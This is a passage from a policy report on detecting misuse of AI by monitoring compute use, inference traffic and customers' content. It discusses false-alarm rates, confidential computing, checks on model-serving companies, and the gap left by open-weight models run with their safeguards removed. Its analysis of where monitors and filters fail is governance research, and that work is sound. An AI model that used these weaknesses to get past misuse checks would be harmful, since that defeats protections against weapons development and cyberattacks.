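Size is not a reliable guide either, because specialised biology models take far less computation than frontier models. EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a large protein model that it announced in 2024. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The 758 H100s in the example above would reach that in less than four days, and an isolated group of 128 chips would need about 23 days. A threshold that low would cover many honest laboratories and drug companies.

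Running a finished model takes even less computing power. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s. Much smaller models are also becoming more useful. A paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), cites a technique that lets a model with four billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using more computation on each question. A good laptop can run a model of that size.

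Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power. They would compare a customer's declared use with its line of business and treat unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory as a warning sign. But these checks would also flag a start-up with a promising drug, and they would miss a well-prepared front company.

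Monitoring might work better against cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues point out that searching code for vulnerabilities benefits from large amounts of inference, so a sudden rise in a customer's use could be a clue. They are unsure whether such a rise would stand out from ordinary demand.

### How false alarms overwhelm true ones

Monitoring all of a provider's customers also produces many false alarms when few of them are malicious. Suppose that a provider has one million customers, ten of whom are trying to make a weapon, and that its monitor flags 90 per cent of malicious customers and only 0.1 per cent of honest ones. The monitor will find nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 innocent people and companies, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers will be malicious. If each investigation took 20 hours, the provider would need about ten full-time investigators for a year.

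A size threshold keeps the list of customers short for identity checks, but it does not help when the people being sought use very little computing power. For half of the flagged customers to be malicious, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 110,000 honest customers.

Even the 0.1 per cent in this example is optimistic. Anthropic's final classifiers would have refused one live request in 2,000, but a customer can make many requests. If false alarms occurred at random at that rate, a customer who made 1,000 requests would have about a 39 per cent chance of setting off at least one. In practice, biologists and chemists would set off most of them, and would do so repeatedly.

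### Ways of inspecting content

A person or a program has to examine a customer's content to find out what the customer is working on. Methods of doing this differ in how much of the content they reveal and to whom.

| Option | What the checker learns | Privacy cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all code and data | Everything it can decrypt | Very high | Encrypted work stays hidden unless customers give up their keys |
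| Review after a specific signal | The logs of flagged customers | Moderate, because software still scans everyone | False alarms, and the provider must be able to see the text |
| Confidential computing | One agreed fact about the job | Low | The customer has to cooperate, and somebody has to define the fact |
| Monitoring usage patterns | The amount and timing of computation | Low | Reveals nothing about the subject |

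Heim and colleagues reject routine access to customers' code and data. Providers promise not to look at either unless the law compels them or a technical fault requires it, and a company that has spent $100 million on a model will not rent from a provider that might leak it. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) compares compulsory access to encryption backdoors, which have long been disputed. A law that made providers build a way to decrypt customers' data would raise questions about free speech and unreasonable searches. It would also create a tool that a thief or another government could use.

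Goemans and colleagues describe a more limited approach for companies that run models on their customers' behalf. Software would scan the traffic and keep logs for inspection only when a highly precise signal pointed to a particular kind of misuse, such as developing a pathogen. They think signals work best in combination. If suspicious text coincided with a jump in computation, a reviewer could open the relevant logs, unless the activity matched a verified user's known work.

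In the example with a million customers, a second test that caught 90 per cent of malicious users and flagged 1 per cent of honest ones would cut the list from about 1,000 names to 18, of whom eight would be malicious. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Both tests might easily flag a vaccine laboratory, so the exception for verified users is very important. Even with the exception, software would read everybody's text, and Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on this scale would be legally and commercially viable.

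With confidential computing, a regulator could check specific facts about a job without seeing the rest of it. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. When a job starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. The regulator can then check the signature to confirm which program ran. A developer could use this to prove that it ran an agreed safety test on the same model it later released, and share the score without sharing the weights.

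That would be valuable evidence for a proof-of-safety requirement, where the developer wants to cooperate, but much less useful for finding misuse. Someone would first have to write a program that recognises weapons work, and that program would make the same mistakes inside the protected area as outside it. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could keep their keys secret from a well-resourced government.

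### Moving the checks to companies that serve models

A company that serves a model to the public can notice misuse more easily than one that only rents out chips, because it handles the text of every request and answer and can follow one user's questions over several weeks.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that regulation should also account for the capability a model gains when it is run. The EU's threshold and the one in Biden's order, since revoked, count only the computation used in training, so they miss the improvement that can come from letting a model work longer on each question or use software tools. In Ansari's illustration, a developer who uses more computation on each answer might reach with 10^24 training operations what would otherwise take 10^26.

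Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. This does not show that they would work as regulation. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them, agreed with five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

The results depend heavily on who is serving the model. Most of the tools rely on the company being honest, and Ansari found none adequate against a government determined to deceive. A dishonest company could switch off its filters or lie about which model it was running. Confidential computing might expose the lie, but only if the law required the company to use it.

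Checks at this stage also affect far more people. A provider that looks for large training runs examines a few dozen companies, while a company that screens requests reads millions of people's questions about their health, work and families. Many of these requests are small and generated by software, so verifying the person behind each one is much harder than verifying a company that rents 10,000 chips. A legislature could reduce the intrusion by requiring identification only for the laboratory topics in the draft rule on weapons advice, and by making companies delete logs that were not flagged.

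Open-weight models are the largest gap. A legislature could extend the duty to companies that host these models for others, since they also handle the text. But the duty would still miss a person who rented one server and ran a private copy with its safeguards removed. At the illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s would cost $24 an hour, and the person renting it would look like any other small customer to the chip provider. Stricter checks on hosted models would give attackers more reason to run private copies.
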